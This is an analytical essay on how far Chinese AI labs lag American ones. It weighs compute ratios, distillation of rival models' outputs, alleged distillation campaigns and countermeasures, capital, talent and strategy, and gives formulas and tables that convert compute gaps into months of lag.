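DeepSeek publishes its weights along with detailed technical reports, and other Chinese labs have built on its designs to some extent. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, notes that Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves compute by having the model look back at only part of the earlier text. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also has a design close to DeepSeek V3's. DeepSeek had already paid for the large runs that showed these designs worked, so the other labs only had to test them in their own models.

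Weights are much harder to reuse than an architecture. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion, and a lab can't simply load one model's weights into a network of a different shape. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, no other open model was close to it in size. Moonshot could borrow DeepSeek's architecture, but it had to train its own models.

DeepSeek also draws on other labs' ideas. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* ("ByteDance's Seed shares its thinking on large models for the first time"), report that a 2024 Seed design called Hyper-Connections led to a similar one at DeepSeek. Hyper-Connections gives a model several parallel paths for passing information from layer to layer. Seed also published VeRL, now one of the main open software packages for reinforcement learning. So Chinese labs seem to share a pool of methods, to which DeepSeek is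 a major contributor.

Companies that aren't trying to reach the frontier save the most from published weights. A company that wants a customer service model can take one of Alibaba's Qwen models and train it a little further on its own data. It skips the main training run but inherits the base model's size and gaps in knowledge. Chan reports that models built on Chinese bases now outpace those built on American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

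### How distillation works

To distill a rival's model, a lab first writes a large number of prompts, such as math problems and programming tasks. It collects the stronger model's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains its own model to predict those answers one token at a time. For an answer made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training reduces this quantity:

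L = −Σ log p(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student model gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to L, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore changes the student most where it was unlikely to write what the teacher wrote.

"Distillation" originally meant training a model on another model's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold more information than the text alone. A lab that distills a rival's closed model usually gets only the text.

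Even so, a model can learn very efficiently from a good teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 5,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. If it never reaches a right answer by itself, it has nothing to learn from. A teacher's solution of the same length shows the student what to write at each of the 5,000 steps.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1 in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. The results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) were:

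| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the 32B model on 4 billion tokens once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a five-thousandth of what it took to train R1. With that training, the model scored within about 10 points of R1 on all three tests. But this relied on Alibaba having already trained the Qwen model and on R1 already existing to learn from.

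The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of it on GPQA, where it scored 33.8 percent. That isn't much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers. The 32B model needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as much arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

### How much compute distillation saves

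Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy. In the Qwen experiment, distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH, so the savings depend heavily on the test.

For a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it can account for at most that sixfold reduction. Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. The mini models do only slightly worse on many benchmarks, but often much worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

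Olmo 3 needed fewer training tokens and the mini models needed fewer weights, and neither reduction converts neatly into compute. A several-fold reduction in compute is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be twofold for one lab and eightfold for another.

The saving also applies only to abilities the teacher already has. It shrinks when the student is much smaller than the teacher, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad abilities.

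A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, especially for agents that work through long tasks. A model trained only on a teacher model's successful attempts hasn't learned what to do after its own mistakes, and it will make some in a 50-step task. It needs practice in environments that respond to its actions, which requires engineers to build the environments and chips to run the training.

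A lab also can't get most of its training data from a rival's outputs. 邓 and 张 cite industry estimates that the leading American labs train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies, and that models generate at least half of the American labs' tokens. To end up with 100 trillion such tokens, a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion, presumably because labs discard or rewrite most of what their models produce. No lab could buy that much from a rival without anyone noticing.

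### What American companies allege

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax:

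| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

The three largest totals are many times the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used on the Qwen models, so they would be enough to matter in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's total is less than half that amount. However, Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning, and even a short grade can be valuable.

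Some of these exchanges may have been unrelated to training. American security agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software.

At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would have cost about $2 million, less than 2 percent of the $141 million it spent on research compute in a year. Anthropic, not MiniMax, also had to supply the chips that generated the tokens.

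Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls more important, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Training the base model and doing reinforcement learning do require them, but the distillation step takes very little compute. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since the company supports the controls and competes with the Chinese labs.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns by April, according to Chan. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement."

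The details the agencies give don't establish that. Billions of tokens are a tiny part of the tens of trillions in a main training run. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

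Chan told Congress that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese labs have also published real innovations. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop," Chinese progress. He supports sanctions against labs that obtain model outputs by fraud, so he has no obvious reason to understate how much those outputs helped them.

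### Did Moonshot distill Claude for Kimi K3?

On July 21, 2026, five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft." He said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

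Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on July 1. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who objected that the government had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. (Counting from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on June 9, Moonshot had 37 days.)

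Xian's reply shows that Fable 5 can't account for most of K3's training, but a lab can train on a rival's answers at the end. If Moonshot had 100 billion tokens from Fable 5, that would be about 1/350 of the 35 trillion tokens assumed earlier for K3's main run. That run would take about 17 days on the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan, so training on the Fable 5 tokens would take a little over an hour. Collecting and checking the answers would take longer, but labs can do that quickly too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

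So Moonshot had time to do what Kratsios alleged, but no public evidence shows that it did. Similar wording in two models is weak evidence that one was deliberately trained on the other's outputs, because the internet is full of AI-written text and a model can pick up another's habits without anyone intending it. Epoch AI describes an analysis of word habits which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it is unsure how seriously to take this kind of evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

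On September 30, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of being behind a "core cluster" of attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1 and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI stopped the campaign on July 28 and published no evidence linking it to Moonshot.

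Most of this activity came after K3's launch, so it can't explain how well K3 did in July. At 10,000 tokens per prompt, the 16,000 prompts also come to only 160 million tokens, compared with 4 billion in the Qwen experiment, although hidden reasoning is more useful for training than ordinary answers.

### Countermeasures

Anthropic has built tools to detect distillation and tightened its checks on certain kinds of accounts. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It shares what it finds with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI banned the accounts it caught, tightened its signup process and fixed the bug that had exposed its models' reasoning. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

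In an April memo, the White House treated covert distillation by hostile states as a national security threat and promised to share intelligence with American labs. In July, Bessent threatened measures including financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List. In September, the three security agencies advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers would be less useful as training data. Companies may sometimes suspect honest customers and sell them worse answers.

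Fedasiuk argues that the government can't enforce a ban on distillation, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He recommends punishing large-scale fraud instead. But it's hard to prove that a lab trained on particular answers. The Next Web points out that detection relies mostly on how customers use a model, and that the finished product shows little evidence of distillation.

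American labs could also keep their best models to themselves or limit them to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, though this would reduce their revenue. Restricting access would work better against distillation than against other kinds of imitation, because rival labs would still learn what was possible from published papers, departing employees and announced results.

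Distillation may become less useful. Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed, expects future models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text, according to 邓 and 张. A rival would then get the answers but little of the reasoning.

### Does scarcity cause imitation?

If Chinese labs imitate because they are short of chips, labs with plenty of chips should imitate less, but it's not clear that they do. Anthropic reportedly reproduced o1's method in two weeks, when it had far more compute than DeepSeek. In October 2025, Seed published Ouro, a model that runs text through the same layers several times, and nearly a year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was reported to have a similar design. OpenAI may have developed the idea independently, but labs with a lot of compute do read other labs' papers.

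American labs have less reason to distill their rivals' models because the leading labs have few stronger models to learn from, while a lab six months behind has several. But a lab can be behind for reasons other than a lack of chips, and distillation would still be a bargain. Even a lab with OpenAI's compute would be unlikely to turn down $2 million worth of useful training data if its model were weak.

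Anthropic's figures don't show that Chinese labs with fewer chips copy more. Alibaba, one of the country's largest buyers of AI infrastructure, allegedly ran the largest campaign to train on Claude's outputs, while DeepSeek, which has few chips, allegedly ran by far the smallest. This is weak evidence, because the figures cover only Claude and only what Anthropic detected.

ByteDance is the most useful comparison. Seed has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Anthropic hasn't accused it of distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes a Chinese report, based on anonymous sources, that ByteDance barred GPT outputs from its training data in 2023. Researchers at Seed have tried to change the policy at least three times since the start of 2025:

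- After DeepSeek released R1, some researchers wanted to add answers from leading American models to Seed's training data.
- Around the end of 2025, American labs were installing Blackwell chips that ByteDance couldn't buy. More researchers came to support distillation as a way to make up for the difference in compute.
- After Moonshot released Kimi K3, researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models, which Seed could run on its own servers.

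ByteDance's management turned down the earlier proposals, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, then rejected the compromise over open-weight models. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance’s Seed team won’t rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that the original news report didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. According to Pekingnology, Seed may still distill its own models.

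The debate about Blackwell chips is the best direct evidence that scarcity encourages imitation. But the other two debates started because a Chinese rival with fewer resources had released a better model. Competition seems to have pushed Seed's researchers toward distillation at least as much as the lack of chips did. Seed didn't distill in the end, although OpenAI has about five times as much compute as Seed.

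Zhu gave a technical reason for the refusal. Adding a lot of distilled data late in training improves the model, but the lab can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was any good, and it doesn't learn how to make such data itself. Political caution may have played a part, since ByteDance owns TikTok and has more to lose in the United States than other Chinese labs. The Information's sources thought it did, while Pekingnology's account gives TikTok "almost zero" weight. The 2023 rule predates the threat of sanctions, but not TikTok's political troubles.

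The policy seems to have held ByteDance back. The Next Web reports that its coding model did worse than models from Z.ai and Moonshot, both of which the US government has accused of distillation. Zhu also admits that Seed is still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If chips were all that mattered, Seed should be ahead of its smaller Chinese rivals.

But distillation isn't the only difference between these labs. Seed also makes video models and has to serve Doubao's many users, so its chip advantage in language research may be much smaller than its advantage in total chips. It could also have made worse research decisions. Seed's Seedance 2.0 is among the best video models, and ByteDance reportedly trained it largely on H20s, so a shortage of good chips didn't keep Seed from the frontier in video.

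## How much of the lag compute accounts for

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute then has what the leader had a year ago, so if nothing but compute mattered, its models would be a year behind. For other numbers, the lag in years is

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is the compute ratio and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. With g = 10, a ratio of 100 gives a lag of two years, because two years of growth make up a factor of 100. The formula is crude, but its predictions can be compared with the recorded lag.

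### Turning a compute ratio into months

The five largest American labs have about ten times as much compute on average as the five largest Chinese ones. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and methods never improved, that gap would put the Chinese labs 18 months behind. If better methods also cut the compute a model needs by a factor of three every year, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year and the lag would be 11 months.

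The 11-month figure assumes that Chinese labs get every new method as soon as American labs do. The 18-month figure also applies to a lab that copies so slowly that its methods are as out of date as its models, because such a lab needs as much physical compute as the leader had 18 months ago. Fast copying therefore shortens the lag by seven or eight months. Real labs fall in between, but probably nearer to 11 months, since getting each new method three months late adds only a little over a month to the lag.

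Chinese models have actually trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Effective compute grows 4.6-fold in seven months, so by the formula that lag corresponds to a ratio of 4.6. Chinese labs therefore do about as well as if they had 2.2 times their actual compute. Distillation alone could account for that, since Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

The difference in compute is more than enough to explain the whole lag. But Chinese labs would not necessarily be four months ahead if they had equal compute, because a lab gains little from distillation when no rival has a better model.

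### Which growth rates to use

How fast compute grows is fairly well known. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a proxy for the amount of compute, because chips improve and rental prices change.

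The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of running open models at a given level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Eli, a writer on the forum LessWrong, estimates 6.3-fold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6-fold, but with training data and model size held fixed.

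The table applies several combinations of these rates to a compute ratio of ten. The last column gives the factor that Chinese labs must make up in some other way to be only seven months behind.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | g | Predicted lag | Factor to make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 14 months | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 13 months | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 months | 2.3 |
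| 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 11 months | 2.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | 28 | 8 months | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 8 months | 1.4 |

Faster compute growth shortens the lag that a given compute advantage produces, because the leader was at the follower's current level more recently. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows only three- to tenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls tenfold annual growth a conservative estimate, so a lead of two years is probably too long.

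The true lag could also be shorter than any in the table. Epoch AI warns that dropping some statistical assumptions could change some efficiency estimates nearly tenfold. If efficiency grew 30-fold a year, the predicted lag would be under six months and Chinese labs would have nothing left to make up. Epoch AI also suspects most of the gains come from better data, which Gundlach's low figure excludes.

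The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 60-fold each year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute could match a new model in under seven months without buying more chips. That is very close to the recorded lag, but the match doesn't explain much because the estimate already includes whatever followers gain from distillation and copying. The estimate also relies on the Artificial Analysis index, on which Chinese models did unusually well until its October 2026 revision.

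### Which ratio to use

By ChinaTalk's count, US companies use about five times as much compute as Chinese companies. At 13.5-fold annual growth, the formula predicts a lag of 7.4 months. That is close to the observed lag, so Chinese labs would have made up almost none of their compute disadvantage by other means.

The formula fits less well for compute ratios between individual labs. OpenAI has about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek, which should put DeepSeek 18 months behind, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's tests. Liang Wenfeng reportedly put DeepSeek's compute at a twentieth of the American leaders' and its lag at 12 to 18 months. Those figures are consistent with the formula, which gives 14 months for a ratio of 20, but independent tests don't support such a long lag.

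Chinese labs don't pool their chips, so the compute ratio between individual US and Chinese labs is probably more useful than the national ratio for explaining the best Chinese model's lag. AI Futures Project predicted a lag of three to six months through 2028 on the assumption that Chinese labs would pool their chips. Chinese models have stayed near the upper end of that range even though each lab has had far less compute than the prediction assumed.

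### Has the lag followed the ratio?

Any doubling of the ratio, such as from five to ten, adds just over three months to the predicted lag, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

The compute ratio has changed too little so far for a good test of its effect on the lag. If the ratio of compute used rose from between five and six at the end of 2025 to eight at the end of 2026, the lag should have grown by less than two months. Estimates of the lag for a single model differ by more than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the capability gap hadn't changed much because the compute gap hadn't either. But the lag would also have stayed steady if it depended on copying.

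The short-term record counts somewhat against compute as an explanation for the lag. The lag of new Chinese flagships fell from eight months in April 2026 to about five in July, even though China's share of the world's compute was probably falling. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, and projected that they would take the lead in late 2027. On the Epoch index, however, the Chinese and American trend lines never crossed.

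Scaling01 suggests several reasons for the faster progress, none of which requires Chinese labs to have gained compute. Following is easier than leading, distillation helps, and the Artificial Analysis index rewards skills that labs can train for directly. American labs may also have been holding back their strongest models.

### The compute behind the best models

Comparing final training runs avoids the problem of how labs divide their compute. Epoch AI reports that the gap between American and Chinese runs has grown, though not dramatically.

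If Liang's figure for the size of the largest American models is right, training them on as much text as Kimi K3 would have taken about seven times as many operations as K3's final run, or 40 times as many if American labs use nearly 200 trillion tokens. The formula predicts lags of nine and 17 months for those ratios, but K3's measured lag is about five months. The size and token figures for the American models are both uncertain, and they may describe newer models than the ones K3 matched.

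K3 doesn't seem to be unusually efficient for its size. Scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the software company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.5 trillion weights each, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. If that is right, Moonshot needed nearly twice as many weights to score close to GPT-5.4 on the Epoch index. K3 also writes more tokens than American models to solve the same problem. Its size and token use make it look less efficient than its training compute alone would suggest.

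CSIS argues that national compute totals hardly matter as long as China can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the leading American training runs, and that China has enough to do so. ByteDance's 36,000 rented B200s in Malaysia support this claim, since they could complete a final training run seven times the size of K3's in about seven weeks. But no Chinese lab has overtaken OpenAI or Anthropic, so being able to do one very large run is evidently not enough without compute for experiments.

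### Do labs with more compute have better models?

The formula should also work between labs in the same country. This table compares its predictions with the results. The American ratios are for the end of 2025 and the Chinese ones are for the end of 2026.

| Lab | Compute as a share of OpenAI's | Predicted lag behind OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | Under 1 month | Behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 |
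| Anthropic | 68% | 2 months | Roughly level with OpenAI |
| SpaceXAI | 36% | 5 months | Grok 3 and 4 probably weak for the compute they took |
| ByteDance's Seed | 19% | 7–8 months | Ahead of Chinese rivals in user votes, behind some in coding |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 18 months | V4 Pro about 8 months behind |

Compute is a poor predictor of how the American labs rank. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch index in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Anthropic was within two points of OpenAI, although nine months earlier it had about two-thirds as much compute. Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic, but its models were behind.

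Meta had 57 percent of OpenAI's compute, so the formula predicts a lag of less than three months. Meta made none of those three leading models. Epoch AI reports that Meta had discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest open-weight model, in favor of a closed one.

These cases are a weak test, though. The American labs differ in compute by less than a factor of three, so the predicted lags are only a few months, and one bad research decision could delay a lab by longer than that.

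Seed and DeepSeek are a better test because Seed has ten times as much compute, which should put it 11 months ahead of DeepSeek. Seed did rank first among Chinese labs in user votes in March 2026, when its Seed 2.0 model was 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the Arena leaderboard (The Next Web, 2026). But user votes are a weak measure of ability, and Seed's coding model did worse than those of Z.ai and Moonshot, which have much less compute.

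The prediction fails partly because of how Seed's chips are counted. If only a third of them are available for research on language models, Seed's compute advantage over DeepSeek is about 3.3 to one and its predicted lead is under six months. Seed also refuses to distill rivals' models, which may reduce its lead. Even so, nobody has shown that Seed leads the other Chinese labs by close to six months.

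The rate of improvement fits the formula somewhat better. By scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gained 25 points a year on the Epoch index, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot 14 each. Under the formula, a lab's speed depends on how fast its compute grows, and the amount it has determines how far behind it is, so Z.ai could improve as fast as OpenAI with a tiny fraction of its compute. Anthropic, whose spending on compute grows faster than OpenAI's, also improved faster. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two labs and Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview.

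Chinese labs with very different amounts of compute have all ended up roughly four to eight months behind the frontier, which is the best evidence that compute alone doesn't explain the lag. Their lags may be similar because they can all learn from the same published methods and American models. But they all have much less compute than OpenAI, so the evidence doesn't show that a Chinese lab could lead without more chips.

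### Money

The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. That is about the same as the compute ratio between labs, which makes it hard to tell the revenue explanation from the compute explanation.

US technology companies also invest far more than their Chinese counterparts. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the US companies' average.

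Most of this money buys compute. AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on staff. Capital therefore contributes to the lag mainly through the compute gap, and only slightly in other ways.

AI Futures Project's other figures allow a rough split of the lag between capital and export controls. It estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that each unit of compute cost them 60 percent more than it would have without the controls. Together these give an American-to-Chinese compute ratio of 6.4 and a predicted lag of 8.6 months. Lower spending accounts for 6.4 of those months and higher prices for 2.2.

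This split probably makes the controls look less important than they are. Chinese companies spent less partly because they couldn't buy the chips they wanted. A chip shortage also reduces future revenue, since a company needs chips to generate the answers it sells. However, Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports would remain even if the United States dropped its controls.

### Talent

The consulting firm BCG (2026) compared the two countries on capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, and attributed the American lead to talent and capital. TIME credits both chips and a larger share of top talent. The Institute for Progress disagrees about talent, because China produces more PhDs in science and engineering, and sees access to chips as America's main advantage. The two sides may be measuring talent differently, since a country can have many graduates and still be short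 of experienced researchers.

AI Futures Project argues that talent matters much less than compute. In its model of future research, a thousandfold increase in top researchers makes progress only 25 times as fast, because the researchers have to wait for experiments. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers."

That conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers. If every tenfold increase in researchers had the same effect, each would nearly triple the speed of progress, and four times as many researchers would nearly double it. If the effect shrank with each increase, the early increases would help even more. Talent could therefore offset a good part of a compute gap, or add to it if the better researchers are in America.

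Access to compute is one reason Chinese researchers move to America, and Wang adds in Freedom Frequency that American labs use their revenue to pay for recruiting. With more chips, Chinese labs would probably keep more of these researchers, but not those who leave for other reasons.

### Data and strategy

Both countries' labs can train on the same public internet, but American labs generate much more training text with their own models. Generating this text takes compute, so a difference in this kind of data is largely an effect of the compute gap. Differences in human labeling are not, and Liang blamed DeepSeek's shortfall in labeling mainly on its late start.

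If better data drives most efficiency gains, Chinese labs can't copy those gains just by reading papers. They have to make the data themselves or distill it from someone else's model. They may therefore be further behind on efficiency than the 11-month calculation assumes, and distillation may be making up more of the difference.

The lag could also be a choice. Brookings describes Chinese companies and policymakers as more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products than in reaching artificial general intelligence first. A company with those priorities might sensibly stop short of the frontier. But Brookings attributes this strategy partly to the shortage of compute and capital.

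The leading Chinese labs also don't seem content with cheap models. Moonshot built the largest open-weight model, ByteDance wants an even larger one, and Z.ai is training one with about 3 trillion weights. Strategy may explain what most Chinese AI companies do, but it only weakly explains why these labs lag.

Even with equal compute, Chinese labs would lag somewhat as long as they continued to follow American ones. Reproducing o1's method took DeepSeek four months and Anthropic a rumored two weeks. Subtracting those delays from the seven-month average lag leaves three to six and a half months to attribute to compute. This range is rough because reproducing one method is easier than building a whole model, but compute probably accounts for between just under half and nearly all of the lag.

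### What the different views predict for 2027

Epoch AI, AI Futures Project and Astral Codex Ten all consider compute the main factor. They point out that DeepSeek, the usual counterexample, had many chips. AI Futures Project cites an estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's real costs, compared with early reports of $6 million. RAND says the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 enabled DeepSeek's rise.

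If these analysts are right, the lag should grow in 2027 as Chinese labs lose access to chips. If strict enforcement doubles the national compute ratio from 6 to 12, as Rhodium Group estimates, the formula adds three months, so a seven-month lag would become ten months. If the Trump administration instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 and the lag grows by less than a month.

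Parekh expects the American lead, now three to six months, to grow to nine, and Ahmed gives nine months as the upper limit. Both attribute the change to tighter chip controls combined with a crackdown on distillation, so a nine-month lag wouldn't by itself show that compute was responsible. If Chinese labs lost half their compute and also everything that now makes up the factor of 2.2, the formula predicts a lag of 14 months. To fall that far behind in one year, they would have to make only five months' worth of American progress in that time.

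Anthropic makes a similar prediction for 2028. In one of its two scenarios, America defends its compute advantage and stays ahead. In the other, America fails to tighten the controls or stop distillation, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit from both tighter controls and an end to distillation.

Chinese AI development shows early signs of slowing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on rented chips could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These claims come from anonymous sources, but they suggest both compute and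 distillation affect the pace of Chinese progress.

Another group, including RAND and CSIS, thinks a compute shortage won't necessarily weaken a country's best model. On this view, China's best models in 2027 should still be four to eight months behind their US counterparts when released, but the shortage would mean fewer releases, higher prices and less use.

To distinguish these views, analysts will have to measure the lag on the day each model is released, because only that lag shows whether the models themselves have fallen further behind. The average lag over the year also depends on how often a lab releases models. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its average lag would grow by three months even if each new model was as close to the frontier as before. The formula gives the same increase for a doubled compute ratio.

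Critics of the controls, including former Nvidia head Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. This can't affect the lag much in 2027, because Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Wang thinks competitive Chinese chips are at least a decade away.

Some critics also argue that scarcity forces Chinese labs to become more efficient. If so, the lag should stay the same or shrink in 2027 despite the loss of chips. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23, could be an example of this efficiency. Z.ai says its new design lets a model with 750 billion weights match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm that, and Z.ai didn't need much more training compute, the critics' argument would be considerably stronger.

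Astral Codex Ten objects that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency, and that anyone who believes scarcity is good for a lab should also want to burden American labs with regulation, which critics of export controls generally don't. This fairly challenges the critics' consistency, but it doesn't settle whether scarcity changes what researchers choose to work on.

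### When AI does more of the research

AI models already help labs develop their successors. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow. A lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, and the leading labs' automated researchers are also better. By AI Futures Project's figures, ten times as many researchers would make progress nearly three times as fast. The capability gap could then grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

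Whether the lag in months would grow depends on how quickly Chinese labs copy American efficiency gains. Suppose AI research doubles the yearly efficiency gain at American labs from threefold to sixfold, so that their effective compute grows 27-fold a year. If Chinese labs copy every gain immediately, the lag shrinks from seven months to five and a half. If Chinese efficiency still only triples each year, the American advantage in effective compute doubles annually, and the lag reaches eight months after one year and 10.6 months after two.

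In the second case, the lag in months would grow by only half over two years, while the American labs would go from having 4.6 times as much effective compute as the Chinese labs to 18 times as much. The lag would grow less than the compute gap because labs would be making more progress each month by then.

Rhodium Group describes the central dispute over the controls as one about how AI research will speed up. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think the first lab to fully automate AI research could gain a decisive lead, so the compute advantage matters most in the next few years. Huang's side expects AI research to speed up gradually and sees more value in keeping China dependent on American chips.

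American labs can also keep these gains private more easily than they could earlier gains. A rival can't distill a model that a lab uses only for its own research, and can't easily work out an unpublished method. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute would then have to discover more for itself.
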